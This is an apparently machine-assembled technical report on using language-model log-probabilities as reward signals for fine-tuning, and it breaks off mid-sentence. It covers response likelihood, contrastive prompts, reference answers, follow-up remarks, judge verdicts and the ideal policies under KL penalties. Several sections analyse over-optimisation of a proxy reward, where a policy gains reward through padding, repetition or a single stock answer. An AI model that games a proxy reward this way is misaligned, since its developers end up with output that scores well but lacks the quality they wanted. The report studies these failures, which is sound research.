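# Language-model log-probabilities as a reward for fine-tuning other models

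## How a language model's log-probabilities can serve as a reward

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to any piece of text. Developers mostly use those probabilities to generate text, but they can also use them to grade existing text, giving higher grades to more probable passages. Researchers have used this grade as the reward for training other language models. That reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to score responses.

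The *scorer* is the model whose probabilities supply the reward, and the *policy* is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, and a language model's action is the next piece of text. Most designs keep the scorer frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the policy changes.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For any preceding text, the network computes one number per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives next-token probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a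 program samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. To score finished text, the program feeds it through the network in a single pass, without sampling, and reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the *sequence likelihood*, the probability of the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

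Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the response is "salt and pepper". The model gives "salt" a probability of 0.5, "and" a probability of 0.2 after "salt", and "pepper" a probability of 0.8 after "salt and". The sequence likelihood is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The likelihood of a text shrinks very fast as the text gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a likelihood of about seven in ten billion, although no single token in it is surprising. Researchers therefore work with the *log-probability*, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely text. The 200-token response has a log-probability of −21.1. The three tokens of "salt and pepper" have log-probabilities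 of −0.693, −1.609 and −0.223, which add up to −2.53, or a mean of −0.84 per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of minus that mean, which is 2.32 in this example. This means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing evenly among 2.32 tokens.

When log-probabilities are used as a reward, it matters whether they are summed or averaged. A token's log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, and a reward based on the sum favours short responses. The mean avoids this bias, but predictable extra tokens can raise it. For example, adding ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each to "salt and pepper" raises the mean from −0.84 to −0.20, even if those tokens are padding.

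### Fine-tuning with a reward

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write, called the policy. The training program draws a prompt $x$, the policy samples one or more responses, and a reward function gives each response $y$ a number $r(x,y)$. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, each sampled response has a direction of adjustment that makes it more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. Many algorithms first subtract an average from the rewards, so even rewards that are never above zero, such as log-probabilities, can make some responses more likely. For example, if four responses to the same prompt have mean log-probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −1.0 and −1.6, their average is −1.0, and the policy shifts towards the two above it and away from the one below.

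In the usual arrangement the number comes from a trained reward model. Ziegler and colleagues showed human labellers four responses to the same input and asked for the best one. They then fitted a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score, so that the response the labeller chose would tend to score highest. The policy trained against that score, with one correction:

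$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is a frozen copy of the model the policy started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. If the policy gives a response ten times the probability that the starting model gives it, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages it from settling on a few stock responses. Subtracting the penalty also adds a likelihood reward, $\beta \log \rho(y \mid x)$, so even ordinary training on human preferences gives some credit for text that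 is likely under a frozen language model.

Human labels are expensive. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 of them for summarisation alone, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, identifies the cost of large-scale annotation as a main limitation of the approach. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimate that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also note that a reward model learns from the early policy's responses, and that the policy's responses become less like these as training continues. Someone then has to collect new labels or keep using an outdated reward model. An off-the-shelf scorer needs no such training, though it may have blind spots of its own.

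Whether the score comes from people, AI labels or a checking program, it is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can compute directly. *Over-optimisation* happens when further training raises the proxy reward while the quality it stands for falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

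Researchers have turned log-probabilities into rewards in five main ways, which differ chiefly in the text whose probability counts.

### Likelihood of the response

The plainest design scores the policy's own response:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log p_S(y \mid c, x)$$

The subscript $S$ marks the scorer, and $c$ is a *task prompt*, an instruction placed before the text so that the likelihood reflects the task. Suppose $x$ is a news report about a flood and $c$ is "Summarise this article in one sentence". A sentence about closed bridges should then get a higher mean log-probability than an equally fluent sentence about football. Without the instruction and the article, the score would only measure how typical each sentence is of English text.

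Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, argue that this number can be read as the model's own preference. They treat the raw numbers that a language model computes for each token as estimates of future reward, and work out which token-by-token rewards would fit those estimates. Added up over a response, these rewards equal its log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. Dividing by length gives the formula above. The derivation does not establish whether that preference matches response quality. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ. For example, "pros and cons" and "cons and pros" mean the same, but the first is probably more frequent in training data and so gets the higher probability. Their scorer is a larger frozen model, and the method needs only prompts.

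*On-policy distillation* applies the same idea token by token. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model's log-probability for each token serves as that token's reward. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is fixed and each token's weight in the update is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A token with probability 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student therefore gets a weight of +0.69. Subtracting the student's log-probability makes the ideal student a copy of the teacher. Otherwise, the student would do best by always writing whatever the teacher makes most probable. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives a task prompt or a set of notes that the student never sees, so that the student learns to act as if it had them. This teacher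 is frozen by default, but the method also allows periodic updates or a teacher that shares the student's changing parameters.

### Difference between two log-probabilities

A common phrase is likely under almost any prompt. One way to cancel that advantage is to score the response twice and subtract:

$$r(x,y) = \log p_S(y \mid c_+, x) - \log p_S(y \mid c_-, x)$$

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a positive prompt $c_+$ that describes an AI bound by strict ethical guidelines and a negative prompt $c_-$ that describes one free to write anything. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, a reply that suggests phoning the neighbour might have a log-probability of −30 under the positive prompt and −34 under the negative one, for a reward of +4. Instructions for forcing the lock might have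 −45 and −38, for a reward of −7. The method compares responses in pairs, so the score for this pair would be 11 in favour of the phone call.

The design rests on the explicit hypothesis that, for a quality such as harmlessness, there is some pair of prompts for which each token that improves the text is more probable with the positive prompt than with the negative one. A badly chosen pair would reward some other contrast, perhaps a formal tone. The scorer is the starting version of the policy, which does all the scoring before training begins and so is effectively frozen. The method needs questions and two handwritten prompts, but no human preference labels.

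The subtraction also works with two models and one prompt, as in $\log p_A(y \mid x) - \log p_B(y \mid x)$. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, a 2024 paper on rewards for reasoning steps, uses a model trained on examples with known outcomes as $A$ and a reference model as $B$. A response gains reward where that training made it more likely. This version needs outcome labels, such as which solutions to a mathematics problem are right, so it is closer to a trained reward model than to an off-the-shelf scorer.

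### Likelihood of a reference answer

When the training data include a known good answer, the reward can ignore whatever answer the policy would have given and look only at its reasoning:

$$r(x,z) = \log \pi(a^{*} \mid x, z)$$

Here $z$ is the reasoning that the policy has written and $a^{*}$ is the *reference answer*. For the question "What is 17 × 6?" the reference answer is 102. After the reasoning "60 plus 42", the probability of 102 might be 0.95, which gives a reward of −0.05. After the mistaken reasoning "60 plus 36", it might be 0.02, which gives −3.91. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out that the calculation takes one pass over the reference answer and doesn't require sampling a new one. The data must pair questions with answers, but the method doesn't need a program that checks whether an answer is correct,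 which may be impossible to write for a long proof or an essay.

In this design, the policy being trained normally does the scoring, using its current parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show from the gradient that each update therefore makes reasoning that leads to the reference answer more likely and also directly raises the probability of the answer, as ordinary supervised training would. If a frozen copy of the starting model did the scoring instead, only the effect on reasoning would remain.

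Several variants combine the token probabilities differently. One uses the plain probability $\pi(a^{*} \mid x, z)$, which equals the expected rate of exact matches but shrinks to almost nothing for long answers. Another divides the log-probability by the answer's length. *RLPR* (2025) averages the token probabilities because their product is too sensitive to small changes in a single token. In its example, the sequences (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) have products that differ by a factor of five, but their averages are 0.54 and 0.55. However, averaging also means that a nearly impossible token hardly changes the score, even though that token may be the one that makes the answer right or wrong.

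### Likelihood of a follow-up remark

People who get a useful reply tend to say thank you, and people who do not tend to complain. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, build a reward on this. They append possible user remarks to the conversation and measure how probable each one is:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F_+|}\sum_{f \in F_+} \log p_S(f \mid x, y) - \frac{1}{|F_-|}\sum_{f \in F_-} \log p_S(f \mid x, y)$$

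$F_+$ is a set of approving remarks and $F_-$ a set of disapproving ones. A response earns a higher reward if it makes "That makes perfect sense!" more likely and "That makes no sense!" less likely. Zhang and colleagues wrote ten remarks of each kind for each of three aspects of helpfulness (understanding, engagingness and following instructions) and averaged the three scores. Because every response is scored with the same remarks, a long or oddly worded remark cannot by itself favour one response over another, and the response's own fluency affects the reward only through its effect on the imagined user.

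The scorer is an instruction-following chat model, used either unchanged or after further training on written feedback. In its basic form, the method needs prompts and the handwritten remarks. It relies on the model having learned how people react to good and bad help, but a user may well thank an assistant for an answer that is pleasant and wrong.

### Probability of a verdict

An *AI judge* is a language model with instructions to rate or compare responses. It can write out its opinion, but a program can also stop at the point where the verdict would begin and read the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, show the judge a student's solution, require "Yes" or "No", and compute

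$$r(x,y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_S(\text{Yes}) - \log p_S(\text{No})}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ controls how sharply. With $\tau = 1$, probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a reward of 0.75. They set scores below a chosen threshold to zero. The result carries more information than a bare yes, since a hesitant verdict earns less than a confident one.

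Lee and colleagues instead ask the judge for a score from 1 to 10, average the ten possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1. A judge that puts a probability of 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9 gives 7.7 before rescaling. (They also use verdict probabilities to make preference labels for a separate reward model.) The judges in both designs are frozen and need only the responses and a grading instruction, not a reference answer. *TOPReward* (2026) applies the method to video. It shows a vision-language model a video of a robot at work and uses the probability of the token "True" as a measure of whether the robot has completed its task.

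## What the mathematics predicts when likelihood is maximised

Real training runs are noisy and stop early, so we first consider a perfect optimiser, which finds the policy with the highest average reward among all possible policies. When the reward is made of log-probabilities, a few lines of algebra show exactly which policy it would choose. Let $p$ be a frozen scorer, and consider a single prompt and a policy $\pi$ that can give any probability to any response.

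### The ideal policy

When the reward is the log-probability of the response and nothing else, the policy's average reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log p(y)$$

The expected reward is an average of the scorer's log-probabilities, weighted by how often the policy writes each response, so it is highest when the policy always writes the scorer's most likely response. For example, if the scorer gives four possible responses, A to D, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20, −1.90 and −3.00. A policy that copies the scorer's probabilities receives an average reward of −1.14, while a policy that only writes A receives −0.69. Pure likelihood training therefore produces a model with one stock answer to each prompt rather than a model that writes like the scorer.

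Adding an entropy term changes this. Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and it is zero for a policy with only one response. With equal weight on the two terms, the objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log p(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is now an exact copy of the scorer. In the example, copying earns −1.14 plus an entropy of 1.14, or zero, while always writing A still earns −0.69. On-policy distillation rewards each token with the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so its average reward per response is this same quantity.

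The divergence in that formula is the *reverse KL*, which averages over text sampled from the policy. *Forward KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over text sampled from the scorer. Both are zero only when the policy matches the scorer exactly, so the choice between them matters only before the policy reaches that point, or if it is too small to reach it. For example, a policy that generates A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, but never C or D, has a reverse KL of only 0.22. Its forward KL is infinite, because the scorer sometimes generates C or D. Reverse KL can therefore be small even when the policy omits some of the scorer's responses, but it penalises text that is improbable under the scorer.

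Many training programs use a KL penalty towards the starting model, as Ziegler and colleagues did, instead of an entropy term. With a starting model $q$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log p(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

To find the optimum, define a new distribution $\pi^{*}(y) = q(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

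$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

The policy does not affect the first term, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi^{*}$. The ideal policy's probability for each response is therefore the starting model's probability multiplied by the scorer's probability raised to the power $1/\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the four responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, ranking them in the reverse of the scorer's order. With $\beta = 0.5$, response A gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025. The four weights add up to 0.05075, so A ends with a probability of 0.49.

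| Response | Scorer $p$ | Starting model $q$ | Ideal policy, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At $\beta = 1$ the most common response is B, which neither model ranks first. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty preserves almost no variety, and the policy again gives a single stock answer almost every time. A very large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model.

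### Length

Because a summed log-probability favours short text, the most likely response may be empty. If the scorer assigns a 1% probability to stopping immediately, the empty response has a log-probability of −4.6. A careful answer of 100 highly predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.2, has a total of −20, which makes it about five million times less likely.

The scorer itself would write that empty response only once in a hundred attempts. Long answers may together hold nearly all of its probability, but there are so many of them that each is very unlikely. A policy that matches the scorer's distribution therefore writes answers of normal length. The policy favours short text when it concentrates on the single most likely response, as it does when the penalty is weak.

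Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes the sum's bias toward short responses but rewards predictable padding, of which repetition is the extreme case. Suppose a response has 20 tokens with a log-probability of −2 each, then repeats a phrase for 180 more tokens at −0.1 each. The sum falls from −40 to −58, but the mean rises from −2 to −0.29. Further repetition at −0.1 per token moves the mean closer to −0.1.

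How much a KL penalty helps depends on the size of that gain. With a mean log-probability as the reward, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(\text{mean}/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a rise of 1.71 in the mean makes this multiplier about 27 million times larger. Even if the starting model writes the looping version only once for every million plain ones, the ideal policy writes it about 27 times as often as the plain one.

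An entropy term works even worse when the reward is the mean log-probability. The scorer's probabilities for all possible texts add up to one, so with summed log-probabilities the total probability of long nonsense stays small. Averaging removes that limit. A string of random tokens might have a mean of −15 at any length, and with GPT-2's vocabulary each extra token multiplies the number of such strings by about 50,000. With equal weight on the mean and the entropy, the best policy writes nonsense up to the length limit, because there are so many nonsense strings to spread probability over. A KL penalty prevents this, since the starting model gives nonsense almost no probability.

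The effect of $\beta$ also depends on whether the reward is the sum or the mean of the token log-probabilities. For responses of 200 tokens, $\beta = 0.1$ raises the scorer's probability to the power 10 if the reward is a sum, but only to the power 0.05 if it is a mean, so the same $\beta$ may be a loose penalty in one experiment and a very tight one in another.

### The claim that next-token training already contains a reward

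So far, this report has treated likelihood as a number that someone chooses to use as a reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Generalist Reward Models*, arguing that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which can be extracted without further training. They use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Gu and colleagues derive their average-log-probability reward in much the same way.

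Suppose a writer chooses each token to maximise the expected reward over the rest of the text, plus an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ that keeps some variety. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total the writer can expect after adding token $a$ to the unfinished text $s$. The writer then picks $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. A language model uses the same formula, the softmax, to turn its raw outputs, or *logits*, into probabilities. Finding the $Q$ that best explains a body of text is therefore the same problem as next-token training, and a trained model's logits are a solution.

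The reward for one token is what remains of $Q$ after subtracting the value of the text it leads to:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the text with $a$ added. Because $Q(s,a)$ equals $\alpha\log p(a \mid s) + V(s)$, the token's reward is also $\alpha\log p(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$. The intermediate values cancel when these rewards are added up over a response, leaving $\alpha\log p(y \mid x) + V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt.

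A two-token reply shows the cancellation, with $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the model's logits are 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", and after "Yes" they are 3 for a full stop and 0 for an exclamation mark. The values of the two positions are 2.31 and 3.05. The reward is 2 − 3.05 = −1.05 for "Yes" and 3 for the full stop, for a total of 1.95. The log-probabilities of the two tokens are −0.31 and −0.05, and adding them to the starting value of 2.31 gives the same total.

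Adding 5 to both logits at the second position leaves every probability the same, because the softmax cancels the change, but the reward for "Yes" drops to −6.05 and the reward for the full stop rises to 8. The rewards for single tokens are thus partly arbitrary, and only the total for the response has a fixed meaning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, many rewards fit the same behaviour, so they compare only preferences between responses and make no claim about the absolute size of the true reward. They also point out that the extra $V$ terms leave the best policy unchanged, so in the ideal case their reward and the plain log-probability lead to the same policy.

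The derivation yields a sum of log-probabilities rather than a mean. Gu and colleagues divide this sum by response length in a separate step, which they say avoids a bias towards longer responses, but a sum of log-probabilities favours shorter ones. Li and colleagues keep the sum but assume that all responses are padded to the same length, so their theorems do not address this length bias.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a standard inverse-reinforcement-learning method as ordinary next-token training plus a second term with weight $\lambda$. This term ties the log-probability of each token to the difference in value between the text before it and the text after it. At $\lambda = 0$ the term disappears, leaving plain next-token training. Next-token training therefore solves a special case of the inverse-reinforcement-learning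 problem, one without the term that would determine the values. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, the full method gave small gains in task scores and more varied text, which suggests that the extra term is useful.

Li and colleagues prove two bounds on how well the extracted reward should perform. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's largest error in any token's log-probability, compared with an ideal "expert" author, and let $H$ be the number of tokens in a response. One bound applies when the reward is used to predict which of two responses is better: the predicted probability is off by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$. This guarantee is weak for long text. With $\alpha = 1$, $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1, which is the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

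Li and colleagues also bound how far a trained model can fall short of the expert's reward. For a model that imitates the expert token by token, the bound grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, because an early mistake leads into unfamiliar text where more mistakes follow. For a policy that maximises the extracted reward, it grows only with $H\varepsilon$. The second policy therefore has the better guarantee, but both bounds are upper limits and don't prove that it is the better policy. As this section's first formula shows, that policy always writes the most likely response. Li and colleagues note that repeating the procedure gains nothing, because the new policy is already the best one for its own extracted reward.

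### Is the training text good behaviour?

For both bounds, Li and colleagues treat the people who wrote the training text as a single expert who is already optimal for the true reward $r^{*}$, apart from the variety that the entropy bonus encourages. Such an expert writes response $y$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(r^{*}(y)/\alpha)$, so the true reward of a response is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of that probability, plus a constant. This assumption already implies that the answers the expert writes more often are better. The theorems add that a well-trained model's log-probabilities are close to the expert's.

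It is sometimes reasonable to assume that the most common answer is correct. People who multiply 17 by 6 correctly all write 102, while those who get it wrong give many different answers, such as 96 and 112, so the right answer is the most common one even if a fair share of people make mistakes. Spelling and grammar work similarly. The assumption is also more plausible for a small set of answers by careful specialists than for text collected from the whole web.

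The assumption fails when many people make the same mistake. If nine writers in ten repeat a popular misconception and one gives the correct account, the assumption puts the misconception ahead by $\alpha\log 9$, or about $2.2\alpha$. It can fail even when most writers are right, because the scorer assigns probability to wordings, not meanings. Suppose 60% of answers are correct but spread evenly over ten phrasings, while 40% are wrong and all use the same words. Each correct phrasing has a probability of 0.06 and the wrong one has 0.4, so a policy that maximises likelihood will always give the wrong answer. The two orders of "pros and cons" that Gu and colleagues discuss are a harmless example of this. They try to correct for it by also presenting the responses as multiple-choice options and mixing in the probability the teacher assigns to each option.

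A task prompt narrows down whose writing the scorer imitates. "You are an experienced doctor" may well produce a better set of imagined authors, but it cannot make their most common answer the best one.

Li and colleagues warn that if the base model has learned biases or errors, training on its own reward could amplify them, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or from fixed rules. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, build on the same extracted reward and call its flaw "mimetic bias", meaning that it measures how typical a line of reasoning is rather than whether each step follows. To correct this, they sample many solutions, keep those whose results pass a check, and reward the policy for staying close to them. The check adds information about correctness that the likelihood did not supply. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor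 Implicit Reward Model?*, also accept that every language model defines an implicit reward, but they consider it a poor one.

### Sharpening

When the scorer is a frozen copy of the starting model, $p$ and $q$ are the same and the ideal policy is proportional to $p(y)^{1+1/\beta}$. In the example, setting $\beta = 1$ squares the scorer's probabilities, and after rescaling, A rises from 0.5 to 0.68 while D falls from 0.05 to less than 0.01. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call this *sharpening* in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. The policy receives no information that the starting model lacked, which raises the question of why it should improve.

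A model can quickly calculate the probability of a finished response, but finding its most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Taking the most likely token at each step can miss it. Suppose a response begins with "The" with probability 0.6 or "A" with probability 0.4. After "The" there are ten equally likely endings, so each full response has a probability of 0.06. After "A", one ending has a probability of 0.9, which gives that full response a probability of 0.36. The step-by-step method misses this response because it starts with "The". Huang and colleagues prove that the method always succeeds once the most likely response has a probability above one half, so even moderate sharpening can make a response that the method would have missed easy to produce.

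They analyse two ways of getting there. One samples $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely of them, and fine-tunes the model on the results. The other uses reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty. For any method that learns about the model only by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities, the cost depends on *coverage*:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p(y^{*}(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

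Here $y^{*}(x)$ is the most likely response to prompt $x$, and the average is over prompts. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 1,000, and it takes about a thousand samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of samples needed must grow roughly in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Keeping the best of $N$ samples needs close to this minimum number, so using the samples more cleverly would not help much.

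$C_{\text{cov}}$ can be very large for long text. If the most likely response has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 1.4 billion. Huang and colleagues offer looser definitions that also accept responses that are nearly the most likely, and they cite evidence that models cover good responses reasonably well on standard tasks. They also show that reinforcement learning with active exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage if the class of possible policies has enough structure.

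Reinforcement learning struggles to separate the best response from close competitors, because their rewards are nearly equal. If the two best responses have log-probabilities of −20.00 and −20.01, and $\beta = 0.1$, even the ideal policy splits its probability between them about 53 to 47. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues give for this approach therefore requires the best response to score higher than the second best by a fixed margin. Keeping the best of $N$ samples needs no margin, since it selects the highest-scoring sample however small the difference.

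The mathematics does not show that the most likely response is a good one. Huang and colleagues call this idea a "tacit assumption" and test it by sampling 50 responses to each question, choosing the one with the highest log-probability, and comparing it with ordinary step-by-step decoding. Across seven models and six reasoning tasks, accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 combinations and fell in 18. The largest relative gain was 127% and the largest loss 15%.

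### A better teacher can make the student worse

A weaker assumption is that the scorer writes better text on average than the policy does. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that this assumption does not make it safe to move the policy towards the scorer with reverse KL.

Suppose there are three possible responses: an excellent one with quality 1, a mediocre one with quality 0.5 and a bad one with quality 0. The student produces them with probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, and the teacher with probabilities 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. The student's average quality is 0.275 and the teacher's is 0.325. An idealised small step that reduces reverse KL multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raised to a small power, then rescales the results to sum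 to 1. With a power of 0.1, the student's new probabilities are 0.064, 0.387 and 0.549, and its average quality drops to 0.257.

The student writes the mediocre response nine times as often as the teacher, so the update lowers that response's probability the most. More than three quarters of the lost probability goes to the bad response, which was already common. Agrawal and colleagues state this as an exact condition. A small step improves quality only if the responses that the student overproduces, relative to the teacher, tend to be its worse ones, which the teacher's higher average quality does not guarantee.

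If ideal steps continue, the student reaches the teacher and its quality of 0.325. Before that, the student's quality falls to about 0.23, and it returns to its starting level only after the student's log-probabilities have covered about four fifths of the distance to the teacher's. A training run that stops early could end anywhere on that path. The outcome is worse without the entropy term. The teacher's most likely response is the bad one, so a policy that maximises only the teacher's log-probability ends with a quality of zero, even though the teacher's quality is higher than the student's was at the start.

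Forward cross-entropy instead trains the student directly on the teacher's probabilities, and has the same optimum as forward KL. Its ideal step moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher. Moving 10% of the way raises average quality from 0.275 to 0.280, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small enough step always helps if the teacher is better on average. The proof assumes that the student can represent the change and that the step does not alter which unfinished texts the student encounters.

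That last condition points to another weakness in common distillation programs, which compare teacher and student at each token but ignore how an early token changes the later text. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the two models disagree only after one particular opening. A program that compares the models one token at a time never learns to change the opening, so its average reward stays at 1/3. Accounting for the later disagreement raises the reward to 2/5.

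Reverse KL is also less stable. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, compare how strongly the two divergences push on each of the student's logits. For forward KL, the push is the student's probability for the token minus the teacher's, which always lies between −1 and 1. For reverse KL, it is

$$\pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{p(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)\right]$$

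where $v$ is the token. The logarithm has no upper limit. Consider a choice between two tokens, one of which has a probability of 0.1 under the student and one in a million under the teacher. Reverse KL pushes that token's logit down with a force of about 1.05, and if the teacher's probability is one in a trillion, the force is 2.29. Forward KL pushes with a force of 0.1 in both cases. The opposite problem arises when the student has almost abandoned a good token. At a student probability of 0.001 and a teacher probability of 0.5, forward KL pulls the token up about 70 times as hard as reverse KL does.

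Piskorz and colleagues prove that a small change in the training texts can change the forward-KL update only slightly, provided the student's logits vary smoothly with its parameters. No such bound exists for reverse KL. Their experiments on models with about a billion parameters fit the theory. With forward KL, average accuracy on three reasoning tasks stayed between 71% and 73% at both learning rates, whichever model wrote the training text. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%.

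How much data would a student need to imitate its teacher well in this sense? Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study a student that may be too small to copy the teacher exactly. From a set $\Pi$ of possible students, the training method picks one, $\hat{\pi}$, using $T$ responses. They look for guarantees of the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,p) \le C_{\text{app}}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) + C_{\text{est}}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}$$

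which hold with probability $1-\delta$. The first term reflects how close the best available student could come, and the second shrinks with more data. If the teacher reveals its whole distribution over next tokens, both constants can be as small as a number $B$ that limits how extreme the disagreements between student and teacher may be.

A likelihood reward gives only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, rather than the teacher's whole distribution over tokens. Liu and colleagues show that learning from this can take far more data. If the student never writes a certain phrase, the reward can't show that the teacher gives it a high probability. Text written by the teacher avoids this problem because it tends to contain the phrases the teacher gives high probability. On such text, single-token probabilities are almost as useful as the whole distribution.

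Even with full information, common training objectives can settle on the wrong student. Liu and colleagues describe a case with two candidate students. The bad candidate often enters a situation that the good one would handle terribly but would almost never enter. If training starts from the bad candidate, its texts contain that situation so often that the good candidate looks worse, and the method never switches to it. Liu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely reach by itself.

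The guarantees for single-token feedback require the teacher to cover every possible student, meaning that no student writes any text more than $e^{B_\infty}$ times as often as the teacher does. This limit may have to be loose for long texts. If a student gives each of 100 tokens twice the teacher's probability, $B_\infty$ must be at least about 69. The theorems guarantee closeness to the teacher but do not address the quality of the text.

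### Is likely text good text?

The scorer's probabilities alone cannot establish how probability relates to quality. In the four-response example, if A to D have qualities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, training at $\beta = 0.5$ raises average quality from 2.0 to 3.3. If they have qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same training with the same scorer lowers it from 3.0 to 1.7, even though the reward rises by the same amount.

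The algebra does at least show what to measure. Let $g(y)$ be the quality of a response and write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that the ideal policy $\pi_\lambda$ is proportional to $q(y)\,p(y)^{\lambda}$. As the penalty loosens and $\lambda$ grows, average quality changes at the rate

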